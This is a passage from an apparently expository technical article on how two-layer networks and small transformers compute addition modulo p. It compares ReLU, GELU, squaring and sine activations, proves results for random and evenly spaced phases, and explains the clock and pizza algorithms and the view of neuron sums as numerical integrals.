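This makes one width special. If n = p, for an odd p of at least 5, every possible t points either straight at one of the neurons or exactly away from one. At those angles the peak is not displaced at all, and the height is the same each time. The logits at one frequency then equal

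constant × |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

with no error. The extra harmonics haven't gone away. The lowest survivors are now 2p − 2 and 2p + 2, and at multiples of π/p their waves coincide with the wanted one. Seven neurons give the correct answer to 5 + 4 mod 7 a logit of 1.302 and both of its neighbours 0.812, exactly as the formula requires.

ReLU wave weights can be exact at finite width, but they need p evenly spaced neurons per frequency, whereas squaring needs three. For p = 113 and all 56 frequencies, that is 6,328 neurons instead of 168.

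Using all frequencies brings back the false peaks at 2a and 2b, though lower ones. The factor |cos(x/2)| has a Fourier series of its own,

|cos(x/2)| = (2/π) · [1 + (2/3)cos x − (2/15)cos 2x + ...]

with x = ω(a − b). Multiplied by the wave in a + b − c and summed over all frequencies, the cos x term gives peaks at 2a and 2b that are one third as high as the correct one. Under squaring they were half as high. The cos 2x term adds shallow dips at 3a − b and 3b − a, one fifteenth as deep as the correct peak is high, and the later terms add smaller ones. The table gives the logits for 5 + 4 mod 7, where the false peaks fall on 3 and 1. In the last row they are slightly more than a third as high as the correct peak, since five neurons per frequency leave some wrinkles.

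| Network | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ReLU neurons, k = 1 | −0.24 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.65 | −0.21 | −0.91 | −0.93 |
| 7 ReLU neurons, k = 1 | −0.29 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 0.81 | −0.29 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| 15 ReLU neurons, all frequencies | −0.67 | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.28 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

### Random phases: the missing proof

All this depends on spacing the phases evenly. Gromov's weights have random phases, and his only evidence that they also work with other activations was their measured accuracy. He wrote in 2023, "We do not have an analytic proof of this fact."

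Two papers from 2026 prove the ReLU case. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, uses Gromov's weights, except that the frequencies start at 0 instead of 1. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* allows any fixed choice of non-zero frequencies, even the same one in every neuron, but requires p to be an odd prime.

Both proofs begin with the average contribution of one neuron to the logit of c. Call the angles in its two input tables A and B. Random phases make them uniform and independent. The output angle is A + B + Δ, where Δ = ω(c − a − b) is zero for the correct answer. Writing u = (A + B)/2 and v = (A − B)/2, the pre-activation is 2cos u cos v, and the average splits into three factors:

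- the 2 in front
- the average of |cos v|, which is 2/π
- the average of ReLU(cos u) · cos(2u + Δ), which is cos(Δ)/(3π)

The last average picks out the second harmonic of the Fourier series and nothing else, because waves of different frequencies average to zero against each other. The product of the three is

average contribution = (4/3π²) · cos(ω(c − a − b)) ≈ 0.135 · cos(ω(c − a − b))

Neither the infinitely many extra harmonics nor a − b affects the average. The factor that depended on a − b has become the constant 2/π, so the average logits are "clock" logits. The remaining step is to show that a large network stays close to its average.

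Swaroop uses the law of large numbers to show that, with probability 1, the network gets every sum right once it is wide enough. With N neurons, the correct answer's total is about 0.135N. For a wrong answer, the cosines cancel over each complete run of p frequencies, so its average total never exceeds 0.135(p − 1), however wide the network is. The random deviations grow more slowly than N, so the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones grows without limit.

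The argument in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also says how wide is enough. Each neuron contributes between −2 and 2, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray, limits the error of each logit. Adding up the chances of a large error over all p answers gives, for one fixed pair a and b,

probability of a wrong answer ≤ 2p · exp(−Ng²/72), with g = (4/3π²)(1 − cos(2π/p))

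Here g is the smallest possible average gap per neuron between the correct answer and a wrong one. The bound is enough to prove the limit, but it greatly overestimates the width needed in practice. For p = 97, getting the bound below 1% takes about 9 billion neurons. Most of the excess comes from allowing every neuron to have the same frequency, which makes g tiny. If the frequencies cover 1 to p − 1 evenly, the same steps give about 38,000 neurons, still far too many.

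Actual networks need a few hundred. Swaroop built them for p = 97 with 40 different draws of the random phases and measured their average accuracy over the questions:

| Neurons | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 96 | 99.7% | 58.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 192 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

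ReLU needs roughly three times as many neurons as squaring to reach a similar accuracy, such as 96 instead of 32 or 192 instead of 64. The paper's noise calculation explains this factor. For the correct answer, one ReLU neuron contributes 0.135 on average with a standard deviation of 0.48, a mean-to-deviation ratio of 0.28. A squaring neuron contributes 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.03, a ratio of 0.485. The ratio for a whole network grows with the square root of its width, so ReLU needs (0.485/0.28)², or about 3, times as many neurons to match squaring.

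Slightly more than half of ReLU's variance comes from its linear half, which contributes nothing to the average. With |x| in place of ReLU, the factor would drop from 3 to about 1.4. Evenly spaced phases remove the linear half completely, whereas random phases only average it out. This is a large part of why five well-placed neurons can do at p = 97 what several hundred random ones barely manage. (Cosines aren't the best input waves for random-phase ReLU networks either. Square waves did slightly better in the same experiment, and the ReLU networks that Swaroop trained had learned something close to them.)

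Huang and Li needed a ReLU solution to prove a generalisation bound for trained networks that add m numbers. They too built one from approximate waves, similar to the "pizza" method. For m = 2 and p = 97, their theorem requires a width of about 1.1 million. They attribute the steep growth in width with m to their proof technique, and say that trained ReLU networks achieve much larger margins at smaller widths.

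### An exact ReLU solution without waves

So far, the difficulty has been building smooth waves from a function with a corner. A ReLU network can also use the corner directly and add the way people do on paper, by computing the ordinary sum and subtracting p if the sum is at least p. Readers can check the construction below by hand.

Let the tables hold the numbers themselves, so that a neuron receives s = a + b, which lies between 0 and 2p − 2. Give the neurons biases, which are constants added to the pre-activation, and use three of them:

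ReLU(s), ReLU(s − p + 1), ReLU(s − p)

If s is at most p − 1, the last two are both zero. If s is p or more, they differ by exactly 1. For whole numbers, their difference is therefore a perfect switch that turns on when the sum wraps round, and the remainder is

r = s − p · [ReLU(s − p + 1) − ReLU(s − p)]

The output layer now has to turn the number r into p scores. It can use

score(c) = 2cr − c² = r² − (c − r)²

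The middle expression is a weighted sum of the three neurons plus a constant −c² for each answer, so the output layer can compute it. The right-hand expression shows that the score is highest at c = r and that the nearest wrong answers are always 1 lower.

For 5 + 4 mod 7, s = 9. The last two neurons output 3 and 2, so r = 9 − 7 = 2. The scores for c = 0 to 6 are 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, −5 and −12, so the correct answer, 2, scores highest. The method also works for sums on either side of the wrap. For 3 + 3, s = 6 and both neurons output 0, so r = 6, and the answer 6 scores 36 against 35 for the answer 5. For 3 + 4, s = 7 and they output 1 and 0, so r = 0. The scores are then −c², which is highest at c = 0. For the largest sum, 6 + 6, s = 12 and they output 6 and 5, so r = 5.

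These logits equal their formula exactly and take three neurons for any p. The biases can be removed. Every question looks up one entry for a and one for b, so half of each hidden bias can go into each entry, and a fourth neuron that always outputs 1 can supply the constants −c². This gives a bias-free ReLU network with one shared table per neuron, the kind Huang and Li study. They prove that such a network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers exactly. For two numbers and p > 2, this bound is negative, so it doesn't restrict the network's size. For longer sums, the switch needs two more neurons for each additional wrap, and 2m neurons are always enough.

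They also prove that no bias-free ReLU network can be exact for two lengths m₁ and m₂ that leave different remainders modulo p. When the input is m copies of the number 1, every pre-activation is m times its value for a single 1. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so all the logits are also scaled by m and their ranking doesn't change. The network therefore gives the same answer for both lengths, although the correct answers, m₁ mod p and m₂ mod p, are different.

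The solution without waves needs very uneven weights. At p = 113, its output weights reach 25,312 and its constants reach 12,544, to give the correct answer a score 1 higher than the next. The wave networks use weights no larger than 1. Training usually penalises large weights, which is a plausible reason why ReLU networks learn approximate waves even though an exact solution with three neurons exists.

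## How do GELU and other activations compare?

GELU resembles ReLU for large inputs but a straight line plus a square for small ones, so how exact a GELU network is depends on the height of the waves in its lookup tables. With squaring or ReLU, changing that height only multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

### GELU's two halves

Like ReLU, GELU splits into a linear half and an even half:

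GELU(x) = x/2 + x · (Φ(x) − ½)

The linear half is the same as ReLU's, and the even half is a smooth version of |x|/2. Expanding Φ in powers of x gives

GELU(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + x⁶/(40√(2π)) − ...

GELU's even part is close to its squared term for small inputs and to ReLU's even part, |x|/2, for large ones. At x = 0.1, GELU's even part is 0.00398, the squared term is 0.00399, and |x|/2 is 0.05. At x = 4, GELU's even part is 1.9999, the squared term is 6.4, and |x|/2 is 2.

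Applying GELU to a cosine produces the same harmonics as ReLU, but their sizes depend on the cosine's amplitude. The table gives these sizes relative to the second harmonic, which the task requires.

| Activation and height of the cosine | 4th harmonic | 6th harmonic | 8th harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring, any height | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU, height 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.00007% |
| GELU, height 1 | 3.9% | 0.14% | 0.0043% |
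| GELU, height 2 | 12.6% | 1.8% | 0.20% |
| ReLU, any height | 20% | 8.6% | 4.8% |

At height 1, GELU's eighth harmonic is about a thousandth the size of ReLU's. The lowest power of x that can produce an eighth harmonic is x⁸, so for small waves the harmonic's relative size shrinks with the sixth power of the height, and halving the height divides it by about 60.

With five evenly spaced neurons, the lowest unwanted harmonic that remains is the eighth. If the tables hold waves of height 1, the pre-activations reach height 2 when a = b. GELU then shifts the peak of the logits by at most 0.002 radians, compared with 0.0265 for ReLU. Five GELU neurons therefore get every sum right for all odd p up to about 1,500, while five ReLU neurons do so only up to 117. Halving the height of the table waves raises GELU's limit to about 70,000. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the GELU network gives the correct answer a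 logit of 1.03 and both of its neighbours 0.64, whereas the ReLU network gives the neighbours 0.648 and 0.625.

GELU also falls between squaring and ReLU in how the logits depend on a − b. The extra factor is close to squaring's cos²(ω(a − b)/2) for small waves and to ReLU's |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| for large ones. With all frequencies and table waves of height 1, the false peaks at 2a and 2b are about 43% as high as the correct one, compared with 50% for squaring and about 33% for ReLU.

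### Multiplying with smooth neurons

GELU's advantage at small inputs is a case of a general result. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, proved that four neurons with a smooth nonlinear activation can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired. Their formula is

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / (4σ″(0))

where σ″(0) is the activation's second derivative at zero. Adding σ(x) to σ(−x) removes every odd power of x, including the linear term. Subtracting the second pair from the first removes the constant. The squared terms leave a multiple of uv, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, and only the fourth and higher even powers remain as errors.

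For GELU, the formula gives

uv · [1 − (u² + v²)/3 + ...]

With u = v = 1, the result is 0.60 instead of 1. To improve the approximation, the network can multiply both inputs by a small number λ before applying the activation and divide the output by λ² afterwards. With λ = 1/10 the result is 0.993, and with λ = 1/100 it is 0.99993. (One sentence of the paper has λ going to infinity, but the approximation becomes exact only as λ goes to zero.) The number of neurons stays at four, but the output weights grow as λ shrinks. Lin and colleagues note that training therefore cannot reach the limit, although a factor of about 10 already gives a reasonably good approximation.

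The result requires σ″(0) to be non-zero. If it is zero, a bias can shift the input to a point where the second derivative isn't zero, and every smooth nonlinear function has such a point. ReLU has none. Its graph is straight on both sides of the corner, and at the corner the second derivative does not exist. The four-neuron combination gives

|u + v| − |u − v|

which is twice the smaller of |u| and |v|, with a minus sign if u and v have opposite signs. Rescaling doesn't help either, since it changes ReLU's input and output by the same factor and leaves the corner as sharp as before.

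Modular addition needs four products per frequency. With four GELU neurons per product, a network that uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies has 8(p − 1) neurons. With λ = 1/10 and the output scaled so that each cosine has height 1, the error formula above gives a total error of less than 0.005p in any logit. The exact logit for the correct answer is p/2 higher than any other, so this GELU network answers every input correctly for every odd p. Its logits are approximate, but a smaller λ brings them as close to the exact values as desired without adding neurons.

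Four neurons per product are more than GELU needs. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) proves that multiplying n numbers in one hidden layer takes 2ⁿ neurons, which would be four for two numbers. The theorem assumes that the low powers in the activation's Taylor series all have non-zero coefficients. Squaring has only one non-zero coefficient and needs two neurons. GELU has no constant term and no x³ term, and three neurons are enough:

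GELU(u + v) − GELU(u) − GELU(v) ≈ 2uv/√(2π)

The linear terms cancel without mirrored neurons, because (u + v) − u − v = 0. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same identity, ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²] = uv, to build a multiplication gate from three approximate squarings.

### Why did GELU do badly with random phases?

Gromov found that GELU needed a very large width with random-phase weights. This seems to contradict the view that GELU lies between squaring and ReLU, since it should then have needed a width between theirs.

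Gromov does not explain the GELU result, but we can infer a likely reason from his formulas. Small waves also make the linear half larger relative to the even half. For an input of 0.1, GELU's linear half is 0.05 and its even half is only 0.004. Random phases cancel the linear half only on average, so with small waves its noise overwhelms the useful signal.

His definition of the network divides each pre-activation by √(2p) before applying the activation. For squaring and ReLU this changes nothing but the overall scale of the logits. For GELU with p = 97, the modulus in several of his other examples, it reduces table waves of height 1 to about 0.07. The mean-to-deviation calculation that explained ReLU's factor of three then gives:

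| Activation | Mean divided by standard deviation, per neuron | Neurons needed relative to squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.485 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.28 | 3 |
| GELU, waves of height 1 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| GELU, waves of height 0.07 | 0.040 | about 140 |

In the last row, the linear half accounts for over 99% of the variance. In Swaroop's experiment, a network with 96 squaring neurons got 99.7% of sums right, so a GELU network would need about 14,000 neurons for a similar result, which fits a "very large width".

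In the appendix that compares activations, Gromov writes the formula with the scaling factor outside the activation. Taken literally, this leaves the waves at height 1. GELU should then have done slightly better than ReLU, which is not what he found. The explanation therefore only works if his code kept the factor inside, as in his main definition. An experiment could test the explanation by giving each neuron a partner with φ₁ and φ₂ both shifted by half a turn. The partner's pre-activation has the opposite sign and its output weights are the same, so the linear halves cancel exactly. If the explanation is right, GELU should then need far fewer neurons.

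### Swapping the activation after training

Trained networks do not have independent random phases, so they provide a different test of which part of an activation matters. In the swap test described earlier, He and colleagues tried five functions in addition to x², |x| and x on a trained ReLU network with 512 neurons.

| Activation at test time | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 1.000 | 0.00000001 |
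| \|x\| | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x² | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 1.000 | 0.00003 |
| x⁸ | 1.000 | 0.051 |
| log(1 + e²ˣ), a form of softplus | 1.000 | 0.0012 |
| eˣ | 1.000 | 0.00065 |
| x | 0.041 | 4.246 |
| x³ | 0.036 | 3.891 |

The functions that work all have a nonzero even part, which is the average of σ(x) and σ(−x). They differ in other ways. Some are flat at zero, others are steep, and eˣ never outputs zero. The even part of eˣ is the hyperbolic cosine, which starts at 1 and grows like x²/2. Softplus equals x + log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), so its even part is a smooth version of |x|, much like GELU's. The two functions that fail, x and x³, are odd, so their even part is zero.

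When phases are symmetric, the odd part of σ cancels for the same reason ReLU's linear half does. Each pair of neurons on opposite sides of the circle contributes σ(x) + σ(−x), which is twice the even part of σ.

These weights work only if the activation has an even part that produces a positive second harmonic. With −x², that harmonic would be negative, which would reverse the ranking and put the correct answer last. He and colleagues did not try GELU, but it should work, because its even part has a positive second harmonic and a shape between those of x² and |x|.

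The false peaks at 2a and 2b could explain why the loss rises from x² to x⁸. With the activation x²ⁿ and all frequencies equally represented, these peaks are n/(n + 1) times as high as the correct one. The ratio is one half for x², two thirds for x⁴ and four fifths for x⁸. The correct answer still scores highest, but its lead is a smaller fraction of its score. The different powers also change the overall scale of the logits, so the false peaks need not account for the whole increase.

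The failure of x³ concerns the trained weights and doesn't rule out cubic activations in general. If a neuron has separate tables, with frequency k for a and 2k for b, then cubing the pre-activation produces the term

3cos²(ωa) cos(2ωb)

Expanding it gives a wave in 2ω(a + b), which the task needs, and other neurons can cancel the leftover waves. A linear activation cannot produce the needed wave.

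*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports a second swap test, using p = 113, separate tables for a and b, and training data with some deliberately wrong answers. After training, replacing ReLU with x² or with a reversed ReLU, max(−x, 0), maintained or improved accuracy on new sums, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers they had memorised. The reversed ReLU equals −x/2 + |x|/2, so it reverses the sign of ReLU's linear half and keeps the even half. The test therefore indicates that the learned rule depends on the even half and suggests that the memorised errors depended partly on the linear half.

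The same paper finds that with wrong labels in the training data, the test accuracy of squaring and GELU networks stopped improving beyond a certain width, at least for widths below 10,000. ReLU networks showed no such limit. One explanation in the paper is that the symmetry of squaring and GELU limits how they can store noise. This makes sense for squaring, which has no odd part, but is less convincing for GELU, because its odd part, x/2, is identical to ReLU's.

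### Squaring is harder to train

Squaring gives the cleanest solution in theory, but He and colleagues found that training with it was often unstable and left the neurons very unequal in size. Neurons whose phases happened to start well aligned grew much faster than the others and dominated the output, so the rest never grew enough to cancel the leftover waves. He and colleagues used ReLU for their main experiments and squaring mostly for the theory.

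Their equations for the early stage of training show how a neuron with a small initial lead comes to dominate. Let α be the height of a neuron's input wave and β the height of its output wave. Once the phases are aligned, α grows at a rate proportional to αβ, and β at a rate proportional to α². A neuron with waves twice as high therefore grows four times as fast, or twice as fast relative to its size, so its lead keeps widening. With ReLU, the output is proportional to α instead of α², so by the same reasoning α grows at a rate proportional to β, and β at a rate proportional to α. Two aligned neurons then grow by the same percentage per step, whatever their size, so the ratio of their sizes stays constant.

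He and colleagues say that normalising the gradient can mitigate the problem. The problem does not always prevent success, since squaring networks trained by Gromov and by Morwani and colleagues learned the wave solution.

### Sine needs only two neurons

All the activations so far need several neurons per frequency to cancel unwanted waves. Huang and Li avoid the unwanted waves altogether by moving the wave from the lookup tables into the activation. The tables then hold plain angles. In the first neuron, the entry for the number j is ωj, and in the second it is ωj + π/4, with ω = 2π/p. Each neuron adds one entry for a and one for b, so the outputs are

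sin(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b) + π/2) = cos(ω(a + b))

The sine function handles the wrap-around, because adding p to a + b adds a full turn to the angle. With output weights sin(ωc) and cos(ωc), the logit is

sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc) + cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) = cos(ω(a + b − c))

These are exact "clock" logits, with no extra factor or leftover terms. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the two neurons output 0.975 and −0.223. These values are also the output weights for the correct answer, c = 2, so its logit is 0.975² + 0.223² = 1.

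Two is the smallest possible number of hidden neurons for a network without biases when p > 2. With a single neuron, the logit for each answer c would be that neuron's output times w(c). Only the answer with the largest weight or the one with the smallest could have the highest logit, so the network could give at most two different answers.

With only one frequency, the correct answer's lead is just 1 − cos(2π/p), which Huang and Li bound from below by 8/p².

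Sine is an odd function, so it should fail if swapped into He and colleagues' trained network, where only the activation's even part matters. That rule holds for tables that contain waves with evenly spread phases, so it doesn't cover Huang and Li's tables, which have neither waves nor evenly spread phases.

The two-neuron sine construction extends to sums of any number of terms. For m terms, the second neuron's entries are ωj + π/(2m), so the shifts still add up to a quarter turn. If the second neuron instead has a bias of π/2, the same two neurons work for sums of every length at once, which ReLU networks without biases cannot do at any width. When p is odd, (p − 1)/2 sine neurons without biases get every sum right at every length, except sums equal to 0 mod p, for which every neuron outputs zero and all the answers tie.

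These advantages also appeared in training. Huang and Li trained two-layer networks on sums of 2 to 19 terms and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums far longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and fell to chance on longer sums. Huang and Li also compared sine, ReLU and GELU in a one-layer transformer that added three numbers modulo 97. Sine reached high test accuracy with substantially fewer examples than ReLU or GELU.

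## How does a sum over ReLU neurons become an integral?

The wave networks described so far mostly had phases that were evenly spaced or drawn at random. Training, by contrast, can leave hundreds of ReLU neurons at irregular phases, and tracking every harmonic of every neuron would be a long calculation. Yip and colleagues avoid this by treating the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral over all possible phases, and that integral has a simple exact value.

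### The clock and the pizza

The integral explains one step of an algorithm that researchers had already identified. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, here a, b and an equals sign, and moves information between them through attention. Normally the attention weights, which set how much information moves from each token, depend on the tokens. In one network, Zhong and colleagues held these weights constant, so attention could only mix a and b in fixed proportions.

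Both networks placed the numbers on circles but added them differently. The network with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described. It adds two angles by multiplying their coordinates, using the identity given earlier for cos(ω(a + b)) and its counterpart for sine. The result is the point on the circle at the angle of the sum, however far apart a and b are. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies a weight that depends on one token by information from another.

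Constant attention cannot multiply a by b. Zhong and colleagues found that the network without ordinary attention used what they call the pizza algorithm, which works with points inside the circle. It begins by averaging the points for a and b, which gives their midpoint:

½(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on one line through the centre. Dividing the disc according to the nearest such line gives 2p slices, with two opposite slices for each answer. The network then doubles the midpoint's angle, so that both ends of a line point in the same direction:

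|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · (cos(ω(a + b)), sin(ω(a + b)))

The output weights compare this arrow with the direction of each candidate c, which produces the pizza logits.

The midpoint carries little information when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs still produce small logits. This dependence on a − b helped Zhong and colleagues tell the pizza and clock algorithms apart. When they restricted the constant-attention network's inputs to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

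Averaging two points and comparing an arrow with fixed directions are both linear operations, so the ReLU layer must double the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by running the layer on every input. Nanda and colleagues had similarly shown that weighted sums of their network's ReLU outputs matched the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. These results describe what the layer computes but don't explain how hundreds of clipped sums double an angle.

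*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, illustrates the difficulty by printing the weights of 44 neurons. The list begins with ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are the coordinates of the layer's input, and a second list gives each neuron's weight in one output direction. The neuron with input weights (1.038, 0.905), which point at about 41°, has an output weight of −1.346. A neuron pointing almost the opposite way, at 219°, has a similar output weight of −1.180, while one at 138°, about a quarter turn from the first, has +1.337. These output weights nearly repeat after half a turn and change sign after a quarter turn, like a wave that completes two cycles per turn.

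### The pattern in the weights

Yip and colleagues looked for this pattern in a constant-attention network, also with p = 59. It had four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for 10,000 passes through the data, after which it answered every pair correctly.

This transformer closely resembles the shared-table networks described earlier. With attention fixed at ½, each neuron receives half the sum of the entries for a and b in the same table. The connections that bypass the ReLU layer contribute little to the logits, which therefore depend almost entirely on the 512 input tables and their output weights.

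Yip and colleagues split each neuron's weights into waves. Most neurons have one dominant frequency, which explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The dominant frequency is almost always the same on both sides. The neurons therefore fall into four groups, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. (Neurons also carry weaker waves, mostly at twice the main frequency, which change the logits when a and b are nearly opposite.)

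Within a group, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. For frequency 12, a line of slope 2 fits the phases with R² > 0.99. Pearce and colleagues built the same relation into their evenly spaced networks, but here training produced it. If we ignore the weaker waves, a neuron with phase φ has an input table proportional to cos(ωj + φ) and output weights proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ).

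The phases also cover the whole circle. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are on average 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart, which implies about 116 neurons. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049 radians, almost as large as the mean, although Yip and colleagues call the spacing roughly uniform. If 116 points were placed on a circle at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to the mean, so by this measure the trained phases are only slightly more regular than random ones.

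However, the spacing between neighbours doesn't reliably predict how accurate the sum is, because neurons also differ in strength and nearby errors can cancel. Yip and colleagues measured errors of only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. With 116 random phases and equal strengths, the typical error would be about 30% of the wave's full height.

### One rectangle per neuron

To see where the integral comes from, take the neurons of one frequency and collect their contributions to the logit of c:

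|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · Σᵢ dᵢ · ReLU(±cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

The sign is that of cos(ω(a − b)/2). The number dᵢ measures the neuron's strength, which is the height of its input wave times the height of its output wave, and is the same for every question. The other two factors depend only on the question and the neuron's phase.

Yip and colleagues sort the neurons by phase and draw each one as a rectangle. Its width is the neuron's strength, rescaled so that all the widths add up to a full circle, 2π. Its height is the product of the last two factors. The rectangle's area is then the neuron's contribution, up to the common scale, with areas below the axis counted as negative. Side by side, the tops of the rectangles follow the curve

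h(φ) = ReLU(±cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ)

and their total area approximates the area under it. Approximating an area by adding up finitely many values of a function is called quadrature, or numerical integration.

For a = b = c = 0, the curve is ReLU(cos φ) · cos 2φ. It is zero on half the circle, rises to 1 at φ = 0, and dips below the axis on either side of this hump. The hump has an area of 0.943 and the two dips together have an area of 0.276, so the net area is 0.667, or ⅔.

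The five-neuron ReLU network from the earlier example of 5 + 4 mod 7 shows the same thing with fewer rectangles. Each is 2π/5, or about 1.257, wide. Two have zero height because their pre-activations are negative. The other three have areas of −0.056, 1.040 and −0.272, which add up to 0.712. The area under the curve is again ⅔, so five neurons overestimate it by about 7% on this question.

### Why the area is a cosine

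The identity behind these calculations is

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. To prove it, write θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ for the angle inside ReLU, and δ = ω(a + b − c) for the angle on the right. Since 2φ = 2θ − ω(a + b), the output factor becomes cos(2θ − δ). The variable θ also runs over a full circle, and the starting point doesn't matter because the integrand repeats. The integral is therefore

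∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − δ) dθ

Next, expand the second cosine as cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ. The term with sin 2θ integrates to zero, since ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. The factor cos δ doesn't depend on θ and moves outside the integral:

cos δ · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ dθ

ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. Using cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin²θ, the remaining integral is

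∫ cos θ · (1 − 2 sin²θ) dθ = [sin θ − ⅔ sin³θ]

evaluated from −π/2 to π/2. The bracket is ⅓ at the upper end and −⅓ at the lower end, so the difference is ⅔.

As before, a negative cos(ω(a − b)/2) makes no difference, because it shifts φ by half a turn and so shifts 2φ by a whole turn. Multiplying by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza logits.

The layer doubles the angle because the output weights, which complete two cycles as φ goes round once, pick out the clipped cosine's second harmonic. If ReLU is split into x/2 and |x|/2, the linear half integrates to zero and |x|/2 supplies the whole ⅔. (An appendix by Yip and colleagues prints these two values the wrong way round.)

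Only the final number depends on ReLU. Any activation applied to a multiple of cos θ gives the same output at θ and −θ, so the sine term always disappears. With one wave per shared table and a doubled output phase, the integral for every activation σ is

cos(ω(a + b − c)) · ∫ σ(2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos θ) · cos 2θ dθ

for table waves of height 1. The remaining integral depends on a − b but not on c. It equals 2π cos²(ω(a − b)/2) for squaring and (4/3)|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| for ReLU. For x and x³ it is zero, which agrees with the failure of both functions in He and colleagues' swap test. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, squaring, ReLU and GELU would therefore all produce a perfect cosine in c, peaking at the correct answer. They differ in how closely a finite number of neurons matches the integral.

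### Three conditions for the infinite-width lens

Yip and colleagues treat a finite layer as a sample from a continuous family of neurons, then study that family with calculus. They call this method the infinite-width lens and state three conditions under which a sum over neurons approximates an integral.

For the sum to become an integral, the neurons must vary along something locally one-dimensional, so that a single number can index them. Each neuron in this network has an input phase and an output phase, but the input phase is sufficient because the doubling rule determines the output phase from it. Each of the four frequencies needs its own integral because the neurons don't vary continuously from one frequency to the next. For example, no neuron has a frequency between 12 and 18.

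Each neuron's strength must be approximately proportional to the space it covers, which Yip and colleagues measure as half the distance between its two neighbours. Rectangles must be wider where neurons are sparse on the circle, because each one represents more of the surrounding phases. The trained network meets this condition only loosely. When Yip and colleagues centred each rectangle on its neuron's phase, the rectangles overlapped in some places and left gaps in others.

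Finally, neighbouring neurons must make similar contributions on every input, so that the tops of the rectangles follow a continuous curve. The curve h(φ) is never steeper than 2, so its height changes by at most about 0.11 across an average gap of 0.054 radians. ReLU's corner doesn't break this condition, because the curve's height is still continuous there and only its slope jumps.

If the conditions hold, one formula can replace a long list of weights. The formula contains a, b and c but no individual neuron.

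### When a finite sum equals its integral

This kind of sum is the simplest rule for integrating over a circle. The rule adds up the function's values at N equally spaced points and multiplies by the spacing, 2π/N. Trefethen and Weideman (2014), in *The Exponentially Convergent Trapezoidal Rule*, trace the discovery of its unusual accuracy to Poisson in the 1820s. They call it the trapezoidal rule, but on a full circle there is little difference between using trapezoids and rectangles.

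The error of this rule comes entirely from harmonics that it integrates incorrectly. A wave that completes m cycles round the circle integrates to zero, and its values at N equally spaced points also add up to zero unless N divides m. In that case every point falls at the same place in the wave's cycle, so the rule integrates the wave as if it were a constant, an effect called aliasing. The total error is exactly the sum of these constants.

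If the function is a finite sum of waves, called a trigonometric polynomial, then using more points than the highest number of cycles avoids aliasing altogether. That highest number is the polynomial's degree, and Trefethen and Weideman state as a corollary that the N-point rule is exact when the degree is less than N.

Squaring produces this kind of function. The earlier expansion of a squaring neuron's contribution to a logit has three terms, which complete zero, two and four cycles as φ goes round the circle. The degree is therefore 4, so five or more evenly spaced neurons give the integral exactly. Pearce and colleagues derived the same condition by direct algebra. As shown earlier, three neurons also work, but four do not.

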